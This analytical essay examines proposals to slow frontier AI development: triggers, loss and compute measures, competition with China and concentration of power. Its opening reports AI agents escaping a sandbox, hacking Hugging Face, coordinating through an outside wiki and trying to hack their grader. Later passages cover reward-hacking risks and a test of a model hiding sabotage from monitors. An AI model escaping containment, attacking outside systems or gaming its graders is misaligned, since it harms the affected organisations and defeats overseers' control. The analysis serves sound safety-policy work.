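In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped from a sandbox, a sealed computing environment with no internet connection. They went online and used a previously unknown security flaw to break into Hugging Face. *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reports that no employee had told them to do this and that nobody at OpenAI knew about it for several days. The agents acted as a group. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) says they attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group's success and tried to hack the system grading them.

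OpenAI had already seen models escaping their sandbox in late May and let the evaluation continue, according to *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026). Other organisations later found that OpenAI's agents had visited them too. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) lists a German software wiki, which the agents used as a message board, and a non-public Medicare statistics portal in Australia. OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations.

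The journalist Higgins (2026) argues in *Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* that reporters and researchers accepted the industry's own story about how powerful its agents are. He thinks OpenAI failed to restrict the agents properly, and that they followed a logical path to an outside server without "hacking" anything. OpenAI's report supports his claim about the poor restrictions. But the agents used a new exploit against another company, which is hard to describe as anything other than hacking.

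The incident shows that models can attack strangers' computers without instructions, that a leading developer can fail to notice for days, and that the victim may be a company that had no say in the risk. It doesn't show that the agents had any goal beyond completing their task, or that only a coordinated response could have prevented the break-in, since OpenAI could have stopped the test in May. The case for common rules is stronger if other companies under the same pressure would also have let the test run. Amodei writes that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, so the problem is probably not limited to OpenAI.

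Amodei accepts that the incident hurt nobody and did little economic damage. He worries about agents that are just as misaligned but more capable. In September he thought that within six to 12 months a swarm of such agents might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is a forecast, and the incident is weak evidence for damage on that scale. But if he is right about the timing, the first escapes in May gave less than a year and a half of warning, far less time than the AI Act took.

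### Why a slowdown might be worth more now than in 2023

In March 2023 an open letter from the Future of Life Institute asked all AI laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Amodei thinks a pause made little sense at the time, because nobody could have done much with the extra months. The models of 2023 couldn't act coherently in the world and weren't capable of much deception or cheating. He compares using them to study alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

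Current models deceive, cheat and break into computers, so researchers can study how those behaviours arise and test ways to prevent them. Amodei calls these models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes that if researchers spent an extra year or two on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability, they could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. He does not want to halt training, and uses "pacing" to mean that companies take enough time to align and safeguard each model and that outsiders confirm they have done so.

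The argument is good for alignment research, but governments could have spent 2023 hiring testers, drafting emergency powers and developing ways to check what a data centre is doing, none of which requires a deceptive model to study. If they had started then, they might have working tools now. Amodei's reasoning could also justify waiting forever, since next year's models will always be better to study than this year's. It needs a rule for when to stop waiting, such as when the next model will add more danger than knowledge. Amodei evidently thinks that point has come, because AI began to advance drastically faster last summer and then the Hugging Face incident happened.

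How much a year of slowdown would help depends on whether lessons from today's models will still hold for much stronger ones. The record so far is mixed. Training on human feedback has remained useful through several generations of models, but reading a model's written reasoning for bad intentions has become less reliable. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, is more pessimistic than Amodei and thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slowdown, even if AI speeds up the safety research. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible and use the time to negotiate with China. If the talks failed because China was determined to race, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing to China.

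### Rivals who keep going

The most common objection to any slowdown is that someone worse will take the lead. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said, "You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (quoted in Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*). President Trump called the push for a slowdown a conspiracy that benefits China, while Chinese state media called it an American strategy of containment (Hsiao, 2026, *Trump calls AI slowdown a conspiracy that helps China*).

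Amodei accepts much of this objection. He wants democratic countries to slow down only as much as they can while staying ahead of China, and he wants strict verification of any deal. But with a lead of six to nine months, American companies could do extra safety work for at most that long before China caught up, which is less than the year or two Amodei hopes for. To get more time, they would need either Chinese agreement or another kind of advantage.

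Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, compared with seven times in other estimates, and that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion to computing power, because designing one experiment often requires the results of the last. Parrack suggests that a 3.5-fold advantage makes research about 1.9 times as fast, which is close to what a square-root rule would give (√3.5 is about 1.87).

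Under that rule, an American company could match its Chinese counterpart's research speed with 29% of its own computing power, even if the Chinese company used all of its computing power for research. With 57%, the American company would have twice as much computing power for research as the Chinese company and work about 1.4 times as fast. The remaining 43% could go to safety, security and customers. Parrack adds that carelessness also causes delays. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already set OpenAI back by weeks to months, so a steadier pace might not be slower.

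The calculation is less reassuring if China pools its computing power while American companies stay separate. An American company with a quarter of the national total would then have 2.25 times as much as the whole Chinese project. The calculation also depends on the American company keeping its discoveries to itself. If China can distil the company's models or steal their weights, faster research won't produce a longer lead. Parrack replies that a lead a rival can steal overnight is an illusion anyway, and that a slower pace would give the companies time to secure their systems.

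How much an American slowdown would shorten the lead over China depends on where Chinese progress comes from. If Chinese companies mainly learn from American models, a slower American frontier will slow them down too, but if their progress is mostly their own, every month of American delay shortens the lead by a month. In either case, Bessent objects to pausing without China, so someone who agrees with him could still want to develop ways to verify a Chinese pause. Without them, no American government will be able to trust one.

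### Preparing for the wrong danger

A plan made early may be designed for the wrong danger. Britain's pandemic plan in 2020 was for influenza, and its official Covid inquiry concluded in 2024 that the government had prepared for the wrong pandemic. AI policy has already had a milder version of this problem. In 2023 American and European officials used the amount of computing power used in training to identify the models that needed most attention. A year later OpenAI's o1-preview got much of its improvement from using more computing power on each answer, which made training compute a poorer guide to what a model could do.

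Some preparation is useful whatever happens. After an outbreak of MERS in 2015, South Korea created a fast procedure for approving diagnostic tests in an emergency, and used it to approve its first Covid test in early February 2020. For AI, the equivalents would be trained evaluators, secure ways to report incidents and a legal power to act quickly. Exact limits on capability go out of date much faster, so an early plan should include a way to revise them.

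The strength of this objection depends on how much of the planning for one threat could be reused for another. If an AI-designed virus and a swarm of hacking agents require completely different staff, tests and powers, an early plan for one will help little with the other. But responding to either would require knowing which developer has the dangerous model and being able to restrict access to it, so the plans probably overlap a good deal.

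### Lives and growth lost to delay

Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei accepts that delaying AI would have victims. A rough calculation shows how much a delay would have to reduce the risk of catastrophe to outweigh those deaths. About 62 million people die each year, or 0.75% of the world's population. On the extreme assumption that AI will prevent every death as soon as it reaches some level of capability, a year's delay would lead to 62 million deaths. The delay would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of AI killing everyone by more than 0.75 percentage points. If AI would prevent only a fifth of deaths, the threshold is 0.15 points. For a catastrophe that would kill a tenth of humanity, each threshold is ten times as high.

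Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote on social media that he puts the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. At that level of risk, a year's delay would be worthwhile, even under the extreme assumption, if it removed about a thirteenth of the risk. For someone who puts the risk at 1%, the delay would have to remove three-quarters of the risk, which is hard to believe.

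Thompson (2026), in *Frontier Overhangs*, objects to giving people who may one day exist the same moral weight as people alive today, because doing so makes almost any innovation seem too dangerous. The arithmetic above counts only people alive today, so the case for a delay doesn't depend on that view. But the arithmetic leaves out poverty, illness and lost income, which all add to the harm of waiting.

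Delaying a model may delay some of its benefits more than others. In SiliconANGLE's *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive admits that he expected far more disruption soon after GPT-4. He now thinks businesses need time to change their software, budgets and procedures before they can use a new model's capabilities. If they are still learning to use the last two models, they lose little by waiting a few months for the next one. The same wait may matter much more in medicine and science, because one laboratory with a better model can make a discovery without waiting for the rest of the economy.

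### A jump after the pause

A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. During a one-year ban on large training runs, factories would still produce chips and researchers would still find better methods. Suppose a developer's computing power grows 2.5-fold over the year, and better methods make each unit of computing power six times as effective. The first training run after the ban would then have 15 times the effective computing power of the last run before it. The frontier would move in one step to roughly where it would have been without the ban.

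That calculation assumes that ideas accumulate at full speed without large experiments, which seems unlikely. Pachocki thinks most new algorithms have come from people with access to a lot of computing power. If so, limiting research computing would also slow down ideas, making the leap smaller. The leap would be larger if only final training runs were limited, because researchers could keep experimenting.

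Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that AI companies shift computing power from capability research to other uses. In their example, a company cuts the share of its computing power spent on capability research from 64% to 19% and raises the share spent on serving customers from 19% to 51%. They roughly estimate that capping capability research at 15% of computing power from January 2027 would delay runaway AI research by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and that the time should be used to negotiate a more durable arrangement.

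Moving chips to customers puts them to use, but it doesn't eliminate the stockpile, because a company could switch the same chips back to research as soon as the cap ended. To prevent a leap, the plan would have to raise the cap in steps, with time for testing after each one.

### Companies that write their own rules

Competition law usually exists to prevent the largest companies from agreeing to do less of something. Thompson believes Amodei's concern about safety is sincere, but also thinks slower progress at the frontier would be commercially convenient. Models have improved so rapidly that several business problems have built up for the leading companies, and a slowdown would give them time to deal with these.

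In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei believes what he writes, but notes that Amodei wasn't worried enough to delay Anthropic's stock market listing. Karpf thinks that all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, and that the company can revise them whenever they get in its way.

Karpf is particularly critical of embedded evaluators, outside assessors with continuing, employee-like access to a company. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors matter because the government requires them and can impose enormous fines. He argues that an evaluator who does the same work as Anthropic's staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for a job there, while one who earns the same salary will depend on people who have invested in the company. He thinks the result would resemble the relationship between the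 energy company Enron and its auditor, Arthur Andersen, which approved Enron's false accounts.

These are strong arguments against leaving the companies to regulate themselves, but not against a coordinated response. Karpf wants much tougher government enforcement, which would itself need preparation. One test of a company's proposal is whether it would force the company to do anything it hasn't already chosen to do. Embedded evaluators do badly on this test because Anthropic had volunteered to accept them. Amodei's later call for a government power to block internal training and deployment does much better, and Lifland supports it too.

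A slowdown would also differ from an ordinary cartel, which raises prices by restricting supply. Under Larsen and Dean's proposal, customers would get more computing power, so prices might fall. The leading companies would still gain by spending less on research to compete with one another. Smaller developers could also benefit if the limits applied only at the frontier and gave them time to catch up. But if every company had to pay for the same monitoring and security, the fixed cost would fall hardest on new entrants. A competition authority could look at prices and the number of entrants to see which effect was larger.

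### A promise to brake later

A plan to stop at some future point may make people more comfortable about racing until then. Executives can tell worried employees that everyone will slow down when the trigger condition is met. Amodei writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely, a promise that requires nothing of the company in the meantime. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) makes a similar complaint about the race to the top, which he thinks also encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence.

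Some people inside the companies no longer accept this reasoning. Axios reports that Jacob Coxon left his research job at Anthropic in September, saying that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly, pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat state proposals for mandatory outside audits while its leaders were warning of the dangers.

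The companies may also have given up less so far than it seems. Lifland's group estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues. Lifland himself thinks the true figure is slightly higher. Amodei called the six weeks very substantial, but he was comparing them with the short leads between companies.

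However, the companies were racing long before anyone had a plan, so abandoning plans would not make them stop. A plan is a weaker excuse for racing if some of its obligations begin immediately, such as sharing test results and giving outsiders access. To check whether companies relax after signing up, one could compare how much computing power they devote to safety before and after. This would require the kind of verified figures that Larsen and Dean want companies to publish.

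### Concentration of power

Slowing down AI takes authority, and whoever has that authority may abuse it. Altman fears that AI could escape human control, but he also fears that frightened people will give up too much liberty in response and leave AI in the hands of a few. A company or government with far better AI than anyone else might use it to rig elections, control the armed forces or make itself impossible to remove, which is a different danger from the high prices a cartel charges.

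Frontier development could remain with several independent companies, continue in those companies under common limits, or move into one merged project. The next table compares these three options. Its accident figures are only illustrations. They are based on a 5% chance of an accident for each of five independent developers, a 1% chance for each of the five if common limits reduce it to that level, and a 5% chance for a single project.

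| | Independent developers | Common limits | One merged project |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure to rush | Strong | Weaker, if the limits hold | None at home, perhaps strong from abroad |
| Chance of at least one accident | 22.6% | 4.9% | 5% |
| Checks on abuse | Rivals and governments | Rivals, governments and the enforcing body | Mainly the government, which may run the project |
| Targets for theft | Several, unevenly protected | Several, with shared security standards | One, extremely valuable |

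A merger would add little protection against accidents if limits on separate companies worked well. It would help most if companies could easily cheat on the limits, since a government can more easily supervise one organisation than five.

*Superintelligence* gave many readers the idea that a single leader might be safer, because nobody could race against it. *Multipolar AI is Underrated* argues the opposite. A single organisation could permanently impose its own values, and the people who rose to the top might be the most ruthless. Fewer outsiders would test its systems, so a deceptive AI might fool its staff more easily. Rival powers that expected one project to take over might attack it first. The essay acknowledges that a world with many developers also has serious dangers, including easier access to weapons and a constant risk that someone will try to seize control.

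The essay's strongest points apply to an extreme case, in which one global authority controls one superintelligent system. A merged American project with courts, elections and foreign competitors would be less dangerous. The essay's remedies for the problems of having many developers are also speculative. One is to have AI systems negotiate on people's behalf and inspect one another's code before making a deal. That could make promises easier to trust, but only if people could already trust the AI systems.

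Proposals for government-led projects differ greatly in how much they would centralise AI development. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach artificial general intelligence before China. It called for multiyear contracts and funding for leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies, but did not propose merging them. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed an international consortium, MAGIC, that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. This would end the race, but member states would have to stop everyone else from developing advanced AI and agree on who controlled the result.

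In a 2024 analysis for Forethought, Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson tentatively concluded that a single Western AI project would do more harm than good. It would end racing between Western companies but could intensify the race with China. It might have better security but would also attract more determined spies. They gave most weight to the loss of checks and balances, because a single project would have no domestic rival and might soon be more powerful than the institutions meant to supervise it.

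On these arguments, common limits look better than either alternative, as long as someone can enforce them. An enforcing body would also gain power, since it would know what every company was working on and could favour one of them. But it wouldn't need to own a frontier model, and companies could challenge its decisions in court. The case for a merger becomes stronger if limits can't be enforced against separate companies.

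### Scientists who held back before

In July 1974 the American biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter about recombinant DNA, the new technique of joining genes from different organisms. They asked scientists everywhere to put off experiments that would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and experiments that would put DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours, into bacteria. Scientists seem to have complied. In February 1975 about 140 of them met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that depended on the risk, including the use of bacteria too weak to survive outside a laboratory. The US National Institutes of Health made such precautions a condition of its grants in 1976, then relaxed them over the following years as the dangers proved smaller than feared.

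The biologists started with a short pause on specific experiments, used the time to write rules, and changed the rules when they learned more. Supporters of pacing want something similar. But the biologists could name the dangerous experiments in advance, whereas AI developers often discover a model's abilities only after training it. Few laboratories could do the work in 1974, most of them relied on public grants, and no company was earning billions from it. The moratorium also did not stop the Soviet Union, which was secretly starting to use genetic engineering in its biological weapons programme and continued after joining the treaty banning such weapons.

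In 1939 the physicist Leo Szilard realised that uranium might sustain a chain reaction and asked colleagues in America and France to keep their results secret from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris published anyway, and within days of its April paper two German chemists wrote to the German army about a possible new explosive. American scientists did organise effective secrecy in 1940, but in 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that the leading physicists had disappeared from the journals, concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin. These physicists hid their research but did not slow it down, so their experience is a closer guide to what happens when AI companies withhold their best models than to what would happen in a pause.

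## What a plan must specify: triggers, limits and actions

The short letter that Paul Berg and his colleagues published in 1974 had most of what a pause needs. It specified which experiments biologists should put off and called for an international meeting early the next year to decide what should follow. OpenAI had a warning before the break-in at Hugging Face but let the evaluation continue.

A plan for frontier AI must specify six things: who it binds, what they measure, which result triggers it, what they must then do, who decides, and what ends it. The last two are easy to neglect because people who want a slowdown think first about how it will start, but a company that has to stop will want to know who can let it resume work.

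### Four designs

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed an early plan in *Coordinated Pausing* (2023). Developers would test their models for dangerous capabilities. If a model failed, its developer would pause some of its research and notify the other developers, which would pause related work. The developers would then study the capability, put precautions in place and resume once they met agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett describe four ways to implement the plan: public pressure, an agreement among developers, a single auditor that tests every developer's models, and a law.

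How much work developers must stop depends on what counts as related work. If one company's model turns out to be good at designing viruses, its rivals might have to stop only their biology projects, or all training of large models, since general training also teaches biology. Stopping only biology projects would disrupt rivals' work only slightly but may not help much. Notifying rivals is also risky, because they all learn that the capability is within reach.

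An if-then commitment is a developer's promise to have certain safeguards in place if a model can do a specified dangerous thing, and to delay the model if those safeguards aren't ready. The companies' safety frameworks consist largely of such promises. Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funds AI safety research, notes that 16 companies signed such commitments at the Seoul summit in 2024, and that people with very different expectations about AI can support them. Someone who thinks AI will never be able to design a virus gives up nothing by promising to stop if it can. The weakness is that each promise usually binds only one company, which is why the leading developers added their clauses about rivals.

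In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* proposed three steps, which need not happen in order. It asks each company to admit embedded evaluators, who would assess its training processes as well as its finished models. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". Governments would seek an arrangement with authoritarian states. In November, Amodei proposed legislation based on five principles. It would require companies to assess risks, undergo tests and audits, and accept embedded evaluators. It would also set speed limits so that AI never takes over its own improvement entirely, and would pace the frontier as a whole. He calls the proposal an early outline, and still considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable.

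Under the speed limit described in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026), a company would wait a set number of days before using a new model that advances the frontier for AI research. Anthropic is trying 14 days. A company that trained four such models a year would do its AI research without its newest model for 56 days a year. The fixed length prevents arguments about when the wait should end. But the wait would also end on schedule if testers found something alarming on day 13, so the limit needs a second rule for bad results.

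In OpenAI's own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November, Altman and Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do.

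| Design | Whom it binds | Trigger | Action | Who decides | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinated pausing | Developers that join, or all of them under a law | A model fails agreed tests | Its developer pauses some work and the others pause related work | Developers, a shared auditor or a regulator | Meeting agreed safety thresholds |
| If-then commitment | Usually one company | A model reaches a named capability | Add safeguards or delay the model | The company | The safeguards are ready |
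| Amodei's speed limit | Frontier developers, under legislation | A company trains a model that advances the frontier | Keep the model out of AI research | Government, with evaluators inside the company | A set number of days |
| OpenAI's evolving limits | All frontier developers | A model reaches a capability threshold | Go no further | Left blank | Proof of adequate safeguards |

Alaga and Schuett leave the tests and thresholds for developers to agree on. Altman and Brockman don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. Mowshowitz (2026) saw a different gap in Amodei's outline, complaining in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that Anthropic preferred tests of capability but had not named a concrete measure. All four designs need something to measure, and the candidate measures fail in different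 ways.

### Training compute

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations it takes to train a model. Pretraining needs roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so training a model with 200 billion parameters on 80 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 200 billion × 80 trillion operations, or just under 10²⁶. A developer knows this number before training starts, and large clusters of chips are hard to hide. President Biden's 2023 executive order and California's SB 53 used 10²⁶ operations as a threshold.

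That threshold now looks far too high for a trigger. Faisal reports that Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. A coordinated response triggered at that level would have missed those models.

Lowering the threshold helps only for a while. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given capability sixfold each year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, a threshold of 10²⁶ would have to fall to 1.7 × 10²⁵ after one year and 2.8 × 10²⁴ after two to cover the same level of capability. By then it would also apply to many small companies and universities. Compute is a poor measure for deciding when developers should stop, though it is still an easy way to choose which ones to look at.

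### Tests for dangerous capabilities

The most direct approach is to test for the danger itself. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), a report by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, describes the most realistic kind of test, a threat simulation. For biological weapons, testers could ask novices to carry out a simulated version of the main steps, some with access to the model and some without, and measure how much more often those with access succeed.

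Such tests are slow and need many people. If 10% of novices succeeded without the model and 20% with it, testers would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting this alarming increase at the usual standard of statistical significance. If recruiting them and running the test take three months, the developer may have a newer model by the time the result arrives.

Written tests are faster, but they become less useful as models improve. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* explains why this matters for safety frameworks, in which companies justify releasing a model partly by showing that its risk is below some level. A model that fails an easy biology test probably can't help much with a weapon, but passing the test is little indication of whether it can. If every available test is too easy, nobody can use test results to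 show that the model is safe. The essay suggests using unsolved problems. These would measure higher levels of capability, but a model's failure would be hard to interpret, since the problem may be too hard for anyone.

### AI's share of AI research

A third option is to measure the share of AI research that AI systems do. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) thinks this deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of model performance. The measure is closely related to recursive self-improvement, which many people fear and which requires AI to take over the research.

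The share of the work is easier to count than the resulting speed, and the two can differ a lot. If AI takes over a fraction *f* of the work and does it *k* times as fast, while people do the rest at their old speed, the whole job goes faster by this factor:

speedup = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

If AI does half of the research work instantly, research is only twice as fast, because the other half takes as long as before. If AI does 90% of the work, the maximum speedup is tenfold, and at 99% it is a hundredfold. A trigger based on AI's share of the work would therefore be least precise at high shares, where precision matters most. An error of a few percentage points there could be the difference between fast research and an intelligence explosion.

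Measuring speed directly avoids this problem, but someone has to estimate how fast the research would have gone without AI. METR needed access to confidential evidence to estimate a twofold speedup at Anthropic. Companies also choose what to count as research, so a company close to a limit could move some of the work to its product teams.

### Pretraining loss and perplexity

OpenAI's preferred measure is pretraining loss, the average negative log-likelihood per token. If a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a text, their negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 2.30. The loss is the average of these, 1.07, and most of it comes from the third token, which the model considered unlikely. The perplexity is *e* raised to the loss, or 2.9.

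In November, OpenAI published the loss, which it calls log-perplexity, for 13 of its models. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) gives the main figures. The other columns here follow from those figures if OpenAI used natural logarithms, as is standard.

| Model | Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.69 | 37% |
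| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.48 | 40% |
| Model that began producing major results in mathematics | 0.76 | 2.14 | 47% |
| Range where OpenAI expects more transformative abilities | 0.68–0.70 | 1.97–2.01 | about 50% |

A large part of any text is easy to predict, and even weak models get it right. The remaining improvement has to come from the hard tokens, such as a line of a program that depends on understanding what the rest of the program does. That is why the fall from 2.7 to 2.1 seems small for the difference between an early chatbot and a model that does original mathematics.

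In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the loss data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, roughly seven times as fast. At the new rate, OpenAI's loss would fall from 0.76 to 0.70 in under five months, compared with nearly three years at the old rate.

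Part of that acceleration could come from the way OpenAI measured it. The test text is a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, and Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI admits the sample is small. He also mentions a concern that the figures may not correct for a change in how the models divide text into tokens, and he reports that the philosopher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the curve is an artifact. If AI models wrote some of the code, later models from the same company might also predict it unusually well. Mowshowitz doubts that the acceleration is an artifact, and the mathematical results suggest a real change. But a trigger would need a larger sample of text from more than one source.

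### Pachocki's proposal and Kaplan's reply

On 22 November, Pachocki (2026) proposed in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers use this measure to set common limits. He thinks most of what AI can do comes from training models to predict text, which he regards as equivalent to training them to compress it. The equivalence is exact, so a model's loss determines how many bits per token a perfect coding scheme based on its predictions would need. This is 1.43 bits at a loss of 0.99 and 1.10 bits at 0.76. The better model could therefore store the same code in 23% less space, because it captures more of the patterns in the code.

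*OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports Pachocki's proposal that developers promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI has reached a concrete milestone. One example of a milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read a model's written reasoning. Developers would also agree on common tests and on ways to check one another's safety claims. Pachocki doesn't say where the first limit should be or when it should begin. He accepts that publishing the figures gives competitors a clearer view of OpenAI's position, but thinks shared safety measures are urgent enough to justify it.

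According to the summary in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026), he also lists four problems. Scores from different companies are hard to compare, a loss figure doesn't correspond to any particular danger, the measure leaves out progress after pretraining, and nobody knows the lowest loss a model could reach. The last problem arises because some of every text is unpredictable, even to a perfect reader. If the lowest possible loss is 0.65, a model at 0.76 has nearly finished improving at predicting text, but if it is 0.3, most of the improvement is still to come.

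Anthropic's chief science officer replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve, called loss an excellent research tool and described three drawbacks of using it as a limit. Only the shapes of the two companies' curves can be compared, because each company measures loss differently.

His first objection is that loss misses reinforcement learning. Kaplan compared OpenAI's losses with scores on Anthropic's internal capability index. oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026) gives these figures from his reply:

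| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

Kaplan concludes that loss gives "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". GPT-4o and o1 had the same loss, but o1 scored 15.5 points higher because OpenAI trained it to reason. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly identical losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140. A loss limit of 0.90 would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was much more capable.

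Anthropic adapted the index from Epoch AI's public one. According to a page of notes called *Epoch AI*, most of the tests Anthropic added are internal, so the two sets of scores aren't directly comparable. Outsiders can't reproduce Anthropic's exact scores, which makes the index weaker evidence. But the objection doesn't depend on those scores, because o1 was plainly better than GPT-4o at mathematics and programming.

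Kaplan's second objection is that a company can change its model's loss without changing what the model can do. Suppose one company's software divides a text into 250 tokens and another's divides it into 200, and both models have a total loss of 250 on the text. The first company reports a loss of 1.0 per token and the second reports 1.25. In this case, dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead would give both companies the same figure.

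Deliberate cheating is harder to prevent. Larsen and colleagues give the example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. It gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite. A careful cheat would be less extreme. If a model with a loss of 0.76 gave a probability of one in a billion to some harmless symbols that make up 1% of the text, each occurrence would add 20.7 to the total loss, and the average would rise to about 0.96. By this measure, the model would be nearly as weak as GPT-3.5. Auditors would notice a missing letter, but they might not agree on whether an unusual training method was a trick or an honest experiment.

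The third objection is that a limit only on pretraining would lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, perhaps with smaller pretrained models. Reinforcement learning can reward cheating that the grader misses, which Mills's sources gave as one reason the strongest models are hard to control. A limit on loss could therefore slow the safer part of training and speed up the riskier part. Kaplan accepts that his evidence is preliminary and circumstantial, according to oaoage. Nobody has tested whether a capable model with more pretraining and less reinforcement learning is easier to control.

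Kaplan wants to track three things instead: a model's capability after all training, its ability to evade monitors, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Auditors inside each company would check the figures. Faisal's account gives no level of any of these at which a developer would have to stop, so Kaplan's reply only partly fills the gap that Mowshowitz complained about.

### Reasons to limit loss anyway

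Larsen and colleagues share most of these doubts but still support the proposal. They think today's pretrained models may already be good enough for further training alone to produce a superhuman AI researcher, which could then build smarter systems despite the limit. They also expect companies to keep discovering better pretraining methods that they aren't allowed to use, so capabilities could jump if someone lifted or broke the limit. But they argue that the limit would gain some time before that, and that developers could add further limits later. They would like the next one to restrict progress in pretraining methods.

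Loss also has practical advantages. A test out of 100 stops being useful when models score 100, but loss keeps falling as models improve. Developers can measure loss during training and stop a run early if necessary. Most tests of dangerous capabilities, by contrast, need a model that can already follow instructions. Developers can also forecast loss from smaller runs, so a developer that expects its next model to reach a loss of 0.70 in March could warn the others in January.

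Unlike training compute, loss reflects improvements in methods. A METR employee who posts as Tenobrus, quoted by Mowshowitz, isn't sure that perplexity is exactly the right measure for pacing but thinks it is much better than compute, because a large part of the recent acceleration seems to come from using compute more efficiently.

A trigger based on the rate at which loss was falling would have fired early in 2026, but one based on capability indices would not have. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two such indices showed no break from their earlier trends. METR researchers hypothesize that the measures diverged because models differ in how much they gain from writing more text before they answer. Until someone tests this, the safest course is to treat a change in either measure as a reason to look more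 closely.

Perplexity is a poor measure for OpenAI's idea of limits "relative to people". In 2022 Buck Shlegeris and colleagues found that people were worse at predicting the next token than even small language models, which could do very little else. Today's frontier models are therefore far past human level on this measure, and a limit on how far AI may exceed people would have to use another test.

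### A trigger from measurement to restart

In a hypothetical agreement, five developers must report whenever a pretraining run reaches a loss of 0.70 on a shared text, or a fully trained model gains eight points on a shared capability index. The agreement includes the second condition because pretraining loss does not reflect gains from reinforcement learning. After either result, the developer must stop and take a monitoring test. Three independent assessors run the test and decide the outcome by majority vote.

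On day 0, one developer's run reaches 0.70. The training software saves a copy of the model and stops the run, and the developer tells the panel. Over the next four days, the assessors repeat the measurement on text the company has never seen and get 0.698. On day 5, the assessors tell the other four developers that someone has reached the limit, but not how. The others may train up to 0.70 but can't go past it until they pass the same test. All five can keep serving customers and doing safety research.

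A raw pretrained model can't do much on its own, so the developer briefly trains it further in a sealed environment. The assessors then tell the model to hide sabotage in 300 programming tasks and count how many attempts the company's monitors catch. The monitors catch 270, or 90%, which is below the agreed standard of 95%. With 300 attempts, the true rate is probably between 86% and 93%, so bad luck is unlikely to explain the shortfall. The stop therefore continues, and the company may not train the model further, use it for research or release it.

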